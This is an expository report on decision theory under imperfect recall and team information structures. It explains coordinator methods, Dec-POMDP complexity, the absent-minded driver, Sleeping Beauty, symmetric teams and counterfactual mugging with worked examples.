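Linear policies can be optimal without partial nesting if nobody has anything useful to signal. In an example from Mahajan and Yüksel, the first member sees a quantity with two sources of error. The second sees it with only one of those errors, and also sees the first member's action. The second member doesn't know what the first saw, but it was only a noisier version of what the second sees.

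### Moving the action out of the observation

Witsenhausen later found a way to make almost any dynamic team static, even if its information isn't partially nested. In the game with the coin, the method replaces the man's observation with the toss of a second fair coin, independent of the woman's pick. It then doubles the utility when the second coin matches her pick and sets it to zero when it doesn't. Each pair of policies has the same prior expected utility as before, because the match occurs half the time and counts double. Her action no longer affects what he sees, because the utility now accounts for that effect.

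For the counterexample, the same change makes y pure noise, independent of x₀, and multiplies the cost by

exp(x₁y − x₁²/2)

which says how much more likely a reading y is if the state is really at x₁ than if it is at 0. Every member can now maximise conditional expected utility just as in a static team. The reduction doesn't make the problem easier in itself, because the exponential factor spoils convexity and Radner's theorem still doesn't apply. It does give numerical methods a fixed set of observations to work with. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) applies this kind of change to the counterexample and compares the costs of its policies with those of earlier ones for several values of k and σ, including the standard benchmark.

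### A coordinator who knows what everyone knows

Members of a real team usually share some information, such as last week's sales figures, and keep the rest to themselves. Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published a method in 2013 that uses the shared part to break up the problem. Malikopoulos (2021), in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, describes it as planning from the viewpoint of a coordinator. The coordinator is imaginary, and the method works as follows:

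1. At each step, divide what each member knows into a common part, which everyone who has yet to act knows or will know, and a private part.
2. Give the coordinator only the common part. He can't tell a member which action to take, because he doesn't know what she has seen privately. He gives her a *prescription* instead, a rule that assigns an action to each thing she might have seen.
3. Keep track of his beliefs about the state of the world and about everyone's private information. He chose the prescriptions, so he knows what each action would reveal and can condition on whatever becomes common.
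4. Work backwards from the last step. For each belief he might hold, choose the prescriptions with the best expected result, counting both the current step and the later ones.
5. Dismiss the coordinator. Every member knows the common information and can repeat his calculation, look up her own prescription and apply it to what she has seen.

The fourth step is possible because common information only accumulates. The coordinator therefore never forgets anything, and his problem can be solved backwards in time, as it could for a single person with perfect memory.

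In the game with the coin, suppose the man also gets a private hint about the coin that is right 80% of the time. At first there is no common information, and the coordinator has four possible prescriptions for the woman. Her pick then becomes common, and he chooses a rule that tells the man how to use his hint:

| Prescription for her | Best prescription for him | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the coin | Name her pick | 9.5 |
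| Pick the opposite | Name the opposite of her pick | 9.5 |
| Always pick 0 | Follow the hint | 8 |
| Always pick 1 | Follow the hint | 7 |

The coordinator can't get stuck with a worse plan as the pair could, because he judges each rule for her by the best use that the man could then make of it. If picking 1 cost 5 instead of 1, copying would be worth 7.5, and he would tell her always to pick 0 and leave the man with his hint. (The two plans worth 9.5 are tied, so the members must also agree on how to break ties.)

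How much the method helps depends on how much information the members share. Nayyar and Teneketzis show that a version of it reduces to ordinary backward planning when each member knows everything that earlier members knew. If there is no common information, the coordinator learns nothing and has to choose all the policies in advance, so they judge the method to be of limited value. Between these extremes, the coordinator still has to search through rules instead of actions. A member with two actions and twenty possible private observations has 2²⁰ prescriptions, about a million, at a single step.

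It is also easy to leave something out of the coordinator's belief. Witsenhausen proposed a simpler summary for teams that share their information after a delay, but Malikopoulos recounts that Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand found an example in which policies based on that summary are not optimal.

### Many steps with private observations

Two robots are searching a damaged building without a radio link. At every step, each robot moves and then receives a reading from its own sensors. The next state of the building, the readings and the shared reward all depend on the current state and both robots' actions, and can be partly random. Computer scientists call this a decentralised partially observed Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a dynamic team in which every member acts many times.

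Each robot's policy needs an entry for every sequence of readings the robot might have had. Suppose there are two actions and two possible readings at each step, and the first action comes before any reading. A search of three steps then needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 entries per robot, which allows 2⁷ = 128 policies for each robot and 16,384 pairs of policies. A search of five steps needs 31 entries per robot and allows 2⁶² pairs, more than four billion billion.

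Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that this kind of growth is unavoidable in general. Deciding whether two agents can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. Roughly, it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions may take exponentially long to write down and check. Someone may still find a fast method for the NP-hard static team problems in the previous section, but provably no method solves Dec-POMDPs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This holds even if the two agents' readings together always reveal the exact state.

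The corresponding problem for a single agent is also hard, but it belongs to PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be easier. A single agent can replace its history with its current probabilities for the state of the world. A robot in a pair can't safely do this, because its partner's next move depends on what the partner has seen. The robot must also consider which readings its partner may have had and which actions its partner's policy would choose in response.

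Like the two people with the map, the robots would have a much easier problem if they could talk. If they exchanged all their readings at every third step, neither would act with more than two readings that the other lacked. At any step, a robot would then have at most four private histories, and the coordinator would have at most 2⁴ = 16 prescriptions for each robot, or 256 pairs, instead of a number that grew with every step. He would still have many possible beliefs to plan for.

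## The same decision occurring more than once in one world

A robot uses a different row of its table after five readings than after four, so although it acts at every step, it uses each row at most once in any search. The derivation for one decision depends on this, because in u(A(f(X)), X) each world uses only one entry of the table, and only once. If an agent can receive the same observation twice in one world and can't tell the two occasions apart, the same entry determines both actions.

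*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes this *absent-mindedness* from ordinary forgetfulness. Suppose a woman makes one decision in the morning and another in the afternoon, when she has forgotten the first. As long as she knows it is afternoon, she makes each decision once. Her morning and afternoon selves are two members of a dynamic team, and the rule applies to each. An absent-minded person, by contrast, can't remember whether she has already made the decision she is facing. Game theorists use the term *imperfect recall* for both conditions.

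### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man planning his drive home. To get home, which has a utility of 4, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a utility of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a utility of 1. The exits look the same to him, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

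Suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit, using a fresh random number each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his prior expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Always leaving is worth 0, always driving on is worth 1, and tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25. The best plan is to drive on with probability p = 2/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3.

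Random numbers normally don't help a team with a prior, but they help the driver because he uses his entry twice. This introduces the p², so the value of his lottery is not an average of the values of always leaving and always driving on. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with proving in 1957 that only absent-minded agents can gain in this way. Tossing a single coin in the bar wouldn't help the driver, because he would then either leave at the first exit or drive to the motel.

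Suppose he adopts the best plan and comes to an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so over many trips three fifths of the exits he comes to are first exits. If he therefore believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first, and considers a new p for this exit and any later one, its expected utility seems to be

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

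where 4 − 3p is the expected utility of a driver who is already at the second exit. This is 1.6 for his old plan and reaches its highest value, 1.8, at p = 1/3. He would like to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would come to an exit. Yet a driver who used p = 1/3 on every trip would average only 1.

If he switches to p = 1/3, the probability that he is at the first exit becomes 3/4, and the same calculation then recommends p = 1/2. The only value he has no reason to change is p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that he has no plan that is both optimal and consistent over time.

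The formula wrongly counts his choice at the second exit twice. That choice affects the first term because he may be at the first exit now and reach the second later, and it affects the second term because he may already be at the second exit. Leaving at the second exit gets him home, so counting that choice twice makes leaving look too attractive.

One might try to repair the formula by letting the probability of being at the first exit, 1/(1 + p), change along with p. The formula then becomes

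2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p)

A commenter on the forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* calculated that this is highest at about p = 0.53, and pointed out that it still counts twice any trip on which the driver reaches both exits. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking of plans, since it multiplies them all equally. But the divisor, 1 + p, does affect it. This is the number of exits he expects to reach, so it is larger for plans that keep him on the road longer, which lowers their scores. Dividing by the probability of an observation didn't change the ranking of actions because they all had the same divisor.

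Piccione and Rubinstein trace the difficulty to Savage's requirement that a state of the world be independent of what the agent does. "Being at the second exit" does not meet this requirement, because the driver gets there only by driving past the first. In this report's terms, it is not part of the world X.

### Holding the choice at the other exit fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations in the bar and at the exit differ, but deny that they lead to any inconsistency. They argue that when the driver is at one exit, he can decide only what to do there. He knows that he will reason in the same way at the other exit, but he should treat the choice there as fixed while he compares his actions here. With p = 2/3 at the other exit, the comparison is:

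| Action now | If this is the first exit (3/5) | If this is the second exit (2/5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Drive on | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from a plan that tells him to leave one time in three. (Piccione and Rubinstein had included this approach in their own paper, crediting conversations with Aumann and Roger Myerson.)

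The tie is not a coincidence. A driver with plan p reaches the first exit with probability 1 and the second with probability p. His undivided score is 4p for leaving and (4 − 3p) + p = 4 − 2p for driving on. The difference, 4 − 6p, is the slope of the prior expected utility, 4p − 3p². Driving on therefore looks better exactly when raising p slightly would improve the plan, and the two actions tie at the top of the curve. For the general case, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the score of an action a as

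Σ_h P(h) · U(a at h)

Here h runs over the occasions on which the agent receives the observation, P(h) is the probability of reaching h under the current policy, and U is the expected utility of taking a at h alone and following the policy on all other occasions. The probabilities P(h) may add up to more than 1. Dividing by their total doesn't change how the two actions rank, because the total depends only on the current policy and is the same for both.

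This is how a member of a team reasons. The driver at the first exit and the driver at the second have the same utility function, and each looks for the best action given what the other does. Here, though, both must use the same policy, and neither knows which of the two he is. Isbell interpreted the problem this way in 1957, as an organisation whose agents have the same interests and receive simple instructions.

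Itzhak Gilboa went further in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, arguing that one can and should describe every decision problem so that no decision occurs twice on the same path. He replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom may act first. If both use the same policy, their only equilibrium is to leave with probability 1/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), point out that Gilboa's agents also have an equilibrium in which one always leaves and the other always drives on. They get home whenever the agent who drives on acts first, so their expected payoff is 2, which the real driver can't achieve.

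*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) takes up the same question in a formal framework in which nobody can pass through the same information set twice. The paper argues that the driver's story contains no contradiction and that the trouble comes from one way of modeling it. It therefore concludes neither that absent-mindedness is incompatible with classical decision theory nor that the framework isn't general.

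A driver can't tell whether his plan is the best one by changing his choice at one exit while holding his choice at the other fixed, for the same reason that a team's person-by-person optimal plan may not be its best. Suppose that leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second 0, and reaching the motel 4. A driver who always leaves knows that any exit he comes to is the first. If he drove on just this once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he sees no reason to change, even though always driving on would get him 4.

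The method also needs the random numbers. With the original utilities, a driver who plans always to leave is sure that he is at the first exit, and would rather drive on now and leave at the next one. A driver who plans always to drive on thinks each exit equally likely, so he expects a utility of 2 from leaving now and 1 from driving on. Neither plan passes the test, although always driving on is the best plan without random numbers. Changing his entry from driving on to leaving would lower his prior expected utility from 1 to 0, because the change applies at both exits. The forum post raises the question of why he shouldn't just remember the plan he made in the bar, or work it out again, and follow it.

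Piccione and Rubinstein agree that sticking to the best advance plan is obviously the right rule to recommend, but they aren't convinced that Aumann and colleagues have explained what is wrong with the other reasoning. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" leads the driver to treat a change of mind now as no evidence about what he will do when identical circumstances arise later. This is a fair question about the driver's beliefs, but the slope calculation shows that holding the other choice fixed gives the correct direction for a small change in the plan, whatever he expects of himself.

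The calculation assumes that his information divides the occasions into separate groups. This assumption fails if a driver recognises the first exit when he is there, but is unsure at the second which of the two it is. Board drops the assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test. Like the bettor in Geanakoplos's example, Board's driver may do worse with more information.

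The same idea can be useful when an absent-minded player faces an opponent. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* shows that a Nash equilibrium may not exist if players randomize independently at each decision, even with two players who have opposed interests and two options each. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) requires only that no player gain by changing the action on one occasion while the actions on other occasions stay fixed. Every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

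### Counting by occasion or by world

The driver's belief of 3/5 comes from counting exits. He could instead count trips and divide the probability of each trip equally among the exits he reaches on it. On one trip in three he reaches only the first exit, and on the others he reaches both, so the probability that he is at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein found both definitions reasonable. But if he uses 2/3 and holds his choice at the other exit fixed, leaving is worth 1.33 and driving on is worth 1.67, so he abandons the best plan.

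The difference is easier to see in the Sleeping Beauty problem because Beauty's actions don't affect how often she acts. The philosopher Adam Elga made the problem well known in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. People disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because a third of all awakenings follow heads.

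*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers a bet that wins her 60 if the coin landed heads and loses her a total of 80 over the two awakenings if it landed tails. This table compares it with a bet that loses half as much:

| How she values accepting | Loses 40 per awakening on tails | Loses 20 per awakening on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prior expected utility of always accepting | −10 | 10 |
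| Heads 1/3, counting only this bet | −6.67 | 6.67 |
| Heads 1/2, counting both bets | −10 | 10 |
| Heads 1/2, counting only this bet | 10 | 20 |
| Heads 1/3, counting both bets | −33.33 | −6.67 |

She should refuse the worse bet and accept the better one. A thirder gets both answers right if she counts only the bet at this awakening, because she already counts each awakening separately. A halfer counts each world once, so she must include every bet in it to get both answers right. A halfer who counts only this bet leaves out half of her losses on tails, and a thirder who counts both bets includes those losses twice. The thirder's −6.67 is the prior value of −10 divided by 1.5, the average number of awakenings. This is ordinary normalisation, since the number of awakenings is the same whether or not she accepts.

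The driver, too, can count by world if he evaluates whole trips. He reaches at least one exit on every trip, so reaching an exit rules nothing out, and the expected utility of using p throughout is still 4p − 3p². If he only replaces 3/5 with 2/3 in the formula that misled him, he gets p = 5/12, which is wrong because the formula still counts the second exit twice.

Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed a related oddity. At an exit, the driver values the best plan at 1.6, so he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to end the trip there, although he would have thought it fair in the bar. He is right to refuse. If the offer is open at both exits, always refusing and always accepting are both worth 4/3. Accepting only sometimes is worth less, because he may refuse at the first exit and then accept at the second, where refusing is worth 2.

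Philosophers usually link the two ways of evaluating an action to causal and evidential decision theory, which disagree about the smoker. A causal decision theorist counts only what this choice causes, so she should be a thirder. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence that she makes the same choice at the other awakening, so she should be a halfer. Briggs (2010), in *Putting a Value on Beauty*, used sure-loss bets to examine these combinations, as Piccione and Rubinstein had done in 1997 for a problem with the same structure. In their version, an agent who counts by world accepts a bet that gains 1.10 or loses 1, and she loses 2 in total whenever she is offered it twice.

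Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study both matched pairs as alternatives to finding the best advance plan. The causal pair has a stronger guarantee when the total payout is a sum of separate payouts, one for each awakening. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that a thirder who uses causal decision theory then always maximises her overall expected payout, whereas a halfer who uses it sometimes does not. The evidential pair is less secure than the table suggests. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) constructs a variant of the problem in which evidential reasoners accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

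When each occasion has its own payout, someone can change her mind without being inconsistent. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a traveller can buy a lottery ticket for 30 dollars at the start of a journey. Half the time the journey ends there. Otherwise she reaches a second stop, forgets the first, and can buy another ticket. Tickets can win only if she reaches the second stop, in which case each wins 100 dollars with probability 1/2. A ticket bought at the start therefore loses her 5 dollars on average, and one bought at the second stop gains 20. She should refuse if she knows she is at the start, but buy if she can't tell where she is, because always buying gains 5 dollars per journey on average.

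### What Beauty cares about

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes the agreement between the matched pairs as a reason to stop arguing about Beauty's probabilities. Her choices can't show whether she is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. His theory uses only what everyone accepts: the coin is fair, the awakenings are identical, and Beauty has a certain utility function. It then selects the policy she would want to follow at every awakening. The derivation here proceeds in a similar way, starting from prior expected utility, and doesn't need a probability of being at one occasion or another.

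Armstrong shows that the Sleeping Beauty problem, as usually stated, leaves out the utility function. The person at one awakening may not care about the person at another, especially in a version where the experimenters create one copy of a person on heads and two on tails, instead of waking one person once or twice. Suppose each copy can pay x for a ticket that is worth 1 if the coin landed tails. If every copy wants to maximise the total wellbeing of all copies, tails gives two gains of 1 − x and heads gives one loss of x, so they should buy at any price below 2/3. If they want to maximise average wellbeing, tails counts as a single gain, so they should buy only below 1/2. A thirder and a halfer would have these same price limits for a single ticket, but here the difference comes from what the copies want.

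A completely selfish copy cares only about its own gain. Two selfish copies have different utility functions, even if they would describe their wishes in the same words, so they are no longer a team. This issue doesn't arise in a problem that has a single utility u(A, X) for each world, as the driver's does.

A decision can also occur twice because somebody simulates the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) returns to the predictor who puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if he expects the agent to leave the transparent box with its $1,000. Suppose he predicts by running a perfect simulation of her, and that she wants the real person to have the money. She can't tell whether she is real or simulated, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it if she is simulated,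 and costs her $1,000 if she is real. Even a causal decision theorist should then take only the opaque box, because 1/2 × $1,000,000 is more than 1/2 × $1,000. The paper examines how far this approach extends to other problems.

### Identical agents bound to one policy

Two taxis that run the same software are in much the same position as Beauty's awakenings. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. The taxis earn 2 in total if they serve different groups and 1 if they both go to the same one. Because they have the same information and follow the same policy, they do best if each tosses a fair coin to choose a group, which earns 1.5 on average.

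McLennan showed that the best policy that interchangeable team members can share is an equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues prove that a locally optimal shared policy is also an equilibrium. If the agents cannot raise their expected utility by all making a small change together, then no single agent can raise it by changing alone, however large the change. The reasoning is the same as for McLennan's jurors. If one taxi could gain by switching to some action, they could all gain by shifting a tiny amount of probability towards it together, because such a small shift hardly ever changes what more than one taxi does. The theorem also covers teams in which only some members are interchangeable, and it holds approximately if their payoffs differ slightly.

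The converse is false. If each group is so large that it needs both taxis, the taxis earn 1 for going to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst policy they could both follow.

Engineers in machine learning often train many agents to use one policy. The theorem implies that once this shared policy has reached a local optimum, they can't improve the result by retraining a single agent. They have to change at least two, and the changes may need to differ. For example, the two taxis earn 1.5 on average under the shared policy, but 1.52 if one goes to work with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Once one taxi becomes more likely to go to work, the other does better by going home, so the pair moves away from the shared policy.

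Emmons and colleagues show that this happens whenever a local optimum requires some agent to randomise, except in degenerate games where, roughly, randomising makes no difference. If the shared policy is deterministic, no small joint change improves it, although a large one might. Suppose ten robots earn 1 if they all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. If they must share a policy, they should all choose a, and small departures from that policy gain them nothing.

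Emmons and colleagues estimated how common unstable policies are by generating games with two to five players and two to five actions each, and searching for the best shared policy in each game. When the payoffs were random, the best policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the numbers of players and actions. The best policy they found was always stable in games where the highest payoffs came from everyone choosing the same action.

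Taxis can avoid such a policy if something distinguishes them. If the one with the lower number plate always goes home and the other always goes to work, they earn 2 every time. The number plate is then part of each taxi's observation, so the two decisions use different rows of the table. The driver could likewise distinguish his decisions by moving a coin from one pocket to the other as he passed an exit, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such memory aids.

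## Actions that affect worlds the observation has ruled out

The absent-minded driver uses one entry of his table twice in the same world. An entry can also affect the outcome in a world where the agent never uses it. In a side note to *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth mentions decision problems in which an action in one world affects other worlds. He thinks something like functional decision theory, described below, would handle them.

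The derivation for one decision could treat the sum over ruled-out worlds as a constant because the utility in world X depended only on A(f(X)), the entry the agent uses there. If somebody can predict the agent's policy and respond to it, the utility may depend on the whole table:

EU(A) = Σ_{X : f(X) = o*} P(X) · u(A, X) + Σ_{X : f(X) ≠ o*} P(X) · u(A, X)

The entry A(o*) can now affect both sums. A term in the second sum depends on A(o*) only if the predictor in that world responds to what the agent would do on seeing o*.

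### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts she would have paid on tails. She first hears of the game when Omega tells her the coin landed tails and asks for the money. She will never meet him again.

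If utility is measured in dollars, her two policies compare as follows:

| What she does if asked | Utility in tails world (0.5) | Utility in heads world (0.5) | Prior expected utility | Conditional expected utility given tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The film searcher could leave out world N because no choice in her "not listed" row affected it. Here, the agent's choice in the "asked" row determines whether she gets $10,000 in the heads world, even though Omega never asks her for anything in that world.

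The same structure can arise without a superhuman predictor. In a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to her opponent. The opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the opponent knows her policy and she always hides the card, p is 1/2 and she loses $0.25 every time. When she holds a low card, showing it would reduce her loss to $0. But if she shows every low card, the opponent can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she has a high card, or $0.50 on average. A threat works similarly, since the shopkeeper's plan for what to do if a rival opens affects the worlds where the rival stays away.

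One reader of Nesov's post suggested a more everyday case. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money on a lottery ticket for you. Only two tickets are left, and one of them wins $10,000. Bob's ticket loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him, but this is weak evidence about the mugging. Other readers replied that you may want to keep Bob's friendship or encourage more favours, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

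### The repaired rule

To choose an action for o*, the agent should keep every world that produces o*, and also every ruled-out world whose utility depends on what her policy does at o*. Write D(o*) for this second group. With the other rows of her table fixed, the best entry is the action a with the highest value of

Σ_{X : f(X) = o*} P(X) · u(A with a at o*, X) + Σ_{X ∈ D(o*)} P(X) · u(A with a at o*, X)

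If D(o*) is empty, only the first sum remains. It equals P(o*) times the conditional expected utility of a, so the original rule is the special case in which no ruled-out world depends on the entry.

A less reliable predictor shows the two rules converging. Suppose Omega reads the agent's policy with probability s and otherwise guesses at random whether she would pay. Paying then changes her prior expected utility by

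−0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × s × 10,000 = −50 + 5,000s

At s = 0 no payment depends on her policy, and the difference is −50, the conditional loss of 100 multiplied by P(o*) = 0.5. Paying is better once s exceeds 0.01, which means the predictor only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time.

Choosing the action for one row at a time may no longer find the best policy. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 only if the agent would have paid in both cases. Paying in both cases has an expected value of $9,900, paying in only one has −$50, and refusing in both has $0. If the agent starts with the policy of refusing in both, changing either row alone lowers her expected value, so she has to compare whole policies.

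### The case for refusing

When Omega makes his request, the coin has already landed tails, and the agent knows that paying will lose her $100 and bring her nothing. A causal decision theorist refuses because paying would cause only the loss. An evidential decision theorist also refuses because, once she knows the coin landed tails, paying is no longer evidence of getting $10,000. The LessWrong wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

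Schwarz defends a similar answer in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers a version of the predictor's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who sees $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both, so Schwarz says taking both is the rational choice. He accepts that most people who take both get only $1,000, while almost all who irrationally take just one get $1,000,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had given the usual explanation, that irrational people will be rich if a good predictor rewards irrational behaviour. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) finds this unsatisfying as a reply to someone who thinks getting more money is evidence of rationality, since it shows only that the causal theory is consistent.

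An agent can refuse to pay without breaking a plan. In the discussion of Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one reader points to what philosophers call sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want to do later and makes only plans she will carry out, so she never plans to pay. But another reader replies that, before the toss, she would still turn herself into someone who pays if she could, which means her way of choosing falls short even by its own standard.

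### Binding oneself beforehand

Nesov describes how an agent who knew about the game in advance could commit herself to paying by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if she refuses Omega's request for $100. Paying would then be her best action even after the coin lands tails, and before the toss the contract would be worth up to $4,950 to her.

In his blog post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that someone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so. He compares this to turning one's future self into an automaton. An agent who has made no commitment still has a choice, so it doesn't follow that she should act as if she had committed. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, many who favoured one box agreed that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent. Evidential decision theory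 recommends taking both boxes in that case, so they were not relying on it. They argued that a commitment to take one box would make the predictor likely to fill it.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the distinction between committing and acting in 2004 with a story. Satan divides an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses 10. Taking each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that being able to bind oneself is valuable, not that Eve's rule is defective.

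Meacham rejects this defence. An agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. A rule's good results in that problem don't excuse its bad results when she can't bind herself. Omniscience would help Eve too, but that is no reason to ignore what a rule requires of agents who aren't omniscient. Meacham accepts that a bad result wouldn't count against a rule if every other rule also led to it, but some rules let Eve stop after finitely many pieces even if she can't bind herself.

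Binding herself also helps a causal decision theorist only if she can do it early enough. If the predictor fills the boxes before she is born, nothing she later signs can affect them. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a prediction based on her DNA at birth. At every point in her life, causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes.

The best plan can recommend an action that isn't the best one available. In Schwarz's Middle Knowledge case, a door on the left leads to $7, and a door on the right leads to two closed boxes, of which the agent may take one. A psychologist has predicted which box the agent would take and put $10 in it, leaving the other empty. Suppose the agent is sure that she will go left and has no idea which box she would take. Each plan to go right and take a particular box has an expected value of $5, so going left is the best plan. But if she went right,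 she would take the box the psychologist predicted and get $10. Going right is therefore the better action, although she has learned nothing since making the plan.

### Choosing by policy

Others hold that the agent should pay even though she has signed nothing. Wei Dai proposed this approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, five months after Nesov's post. Dai imagines a computer program that knows its own source code and has a string of data containing all its memories and perceptions, and asks what it should output. His answer became known as *updateless decision theory*. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) gives the calculation as

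EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a possible history, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the program implements f, and U is its utility. The program finds the best f before considering its input, and then looks up the output. Because it compares whole mappings, it also finds the best policy when Omega asks after both heads and tails.

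Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory*, which *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes as choosing the output of one's decision function while remembering that the same function may be at work elsewhere. Omega's prediction is one such place. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates the original theory's unusual notion of causation from its refusal to condition on the observation. The paper stresses that choosing a policy is not enough if the agent still conditions on the observation. An agent who conditions on tails and then compares the policies "pay" and "refuse" still values them at −100 and 0.

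Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* tells the agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It chooses the strategy CS with the highest value of

CoEU(CS) = Σ_w ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

where ic and iu are her initial probabilities and utilities. Replacing ic(w : CS) with an evidential or a causal probability gives two versions of the theory. Neither requires her to have made a plan or to have any willpower. Nor does she ignore what she learns, because the strategy can assign different actions to different states of knowledge.

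An example that Meacham takes from Arntzenius shows how choosing by policy can help an evidential decision theorist. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. Either way, the Red Sox bet then looks $1 better, so she bets on the Red Sox every time and loses $7 on average. Always betting on the Yankees would gain $7 on average, and she would choose that policy if she compared policies in advance.

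*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that choosing by policy never does worse than conditioning, because an agent who chooses a policy can choose to act as if she had conditioned, while an agent who conditions can't always follow the best policy. The argument is sound if prior expected utility is the measure of success, but someone who refuses to pay Omega doubts that this is still the right measure once the coin has landed.

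Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often say one theory performs better than another without defining performance. He proposes comparing the average results if everyone in a population had to follow the same theory. If everyone who might meet Omega had to pay on tails, their average gain would be $4,950. If the population included only people whose coins had already landed tails, the average would be a loss of $100. Choosing the population therefore raises the same question of whether to count the heads world. Sjölander proves that his own theory is optimal on the assumption that the theory people follow has no direct effect on their utility. Omega violates this assumption in the heads world, where people have no choice to make but he rewards them for how they would have chosen on tails.

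*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives much the same advice but describes the reason to pay as something like cooperation with one's past self, rather than as part of decision theory. On this view, someone can agree that refusing has the higher expected utility now and still think she ought to pay, much as she might keep a promise.

### Which prior to use

The sum of 4,950 uses a probability of 0.5 for heads, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where this number comes from. The agent may never have held that probability, since she already knew the result when she heard about the game. She doesn't need an exact value, because paying is the better policy whenever the prior probability of heads is above 1/101, or about 1%. But if the prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, she should refuse.

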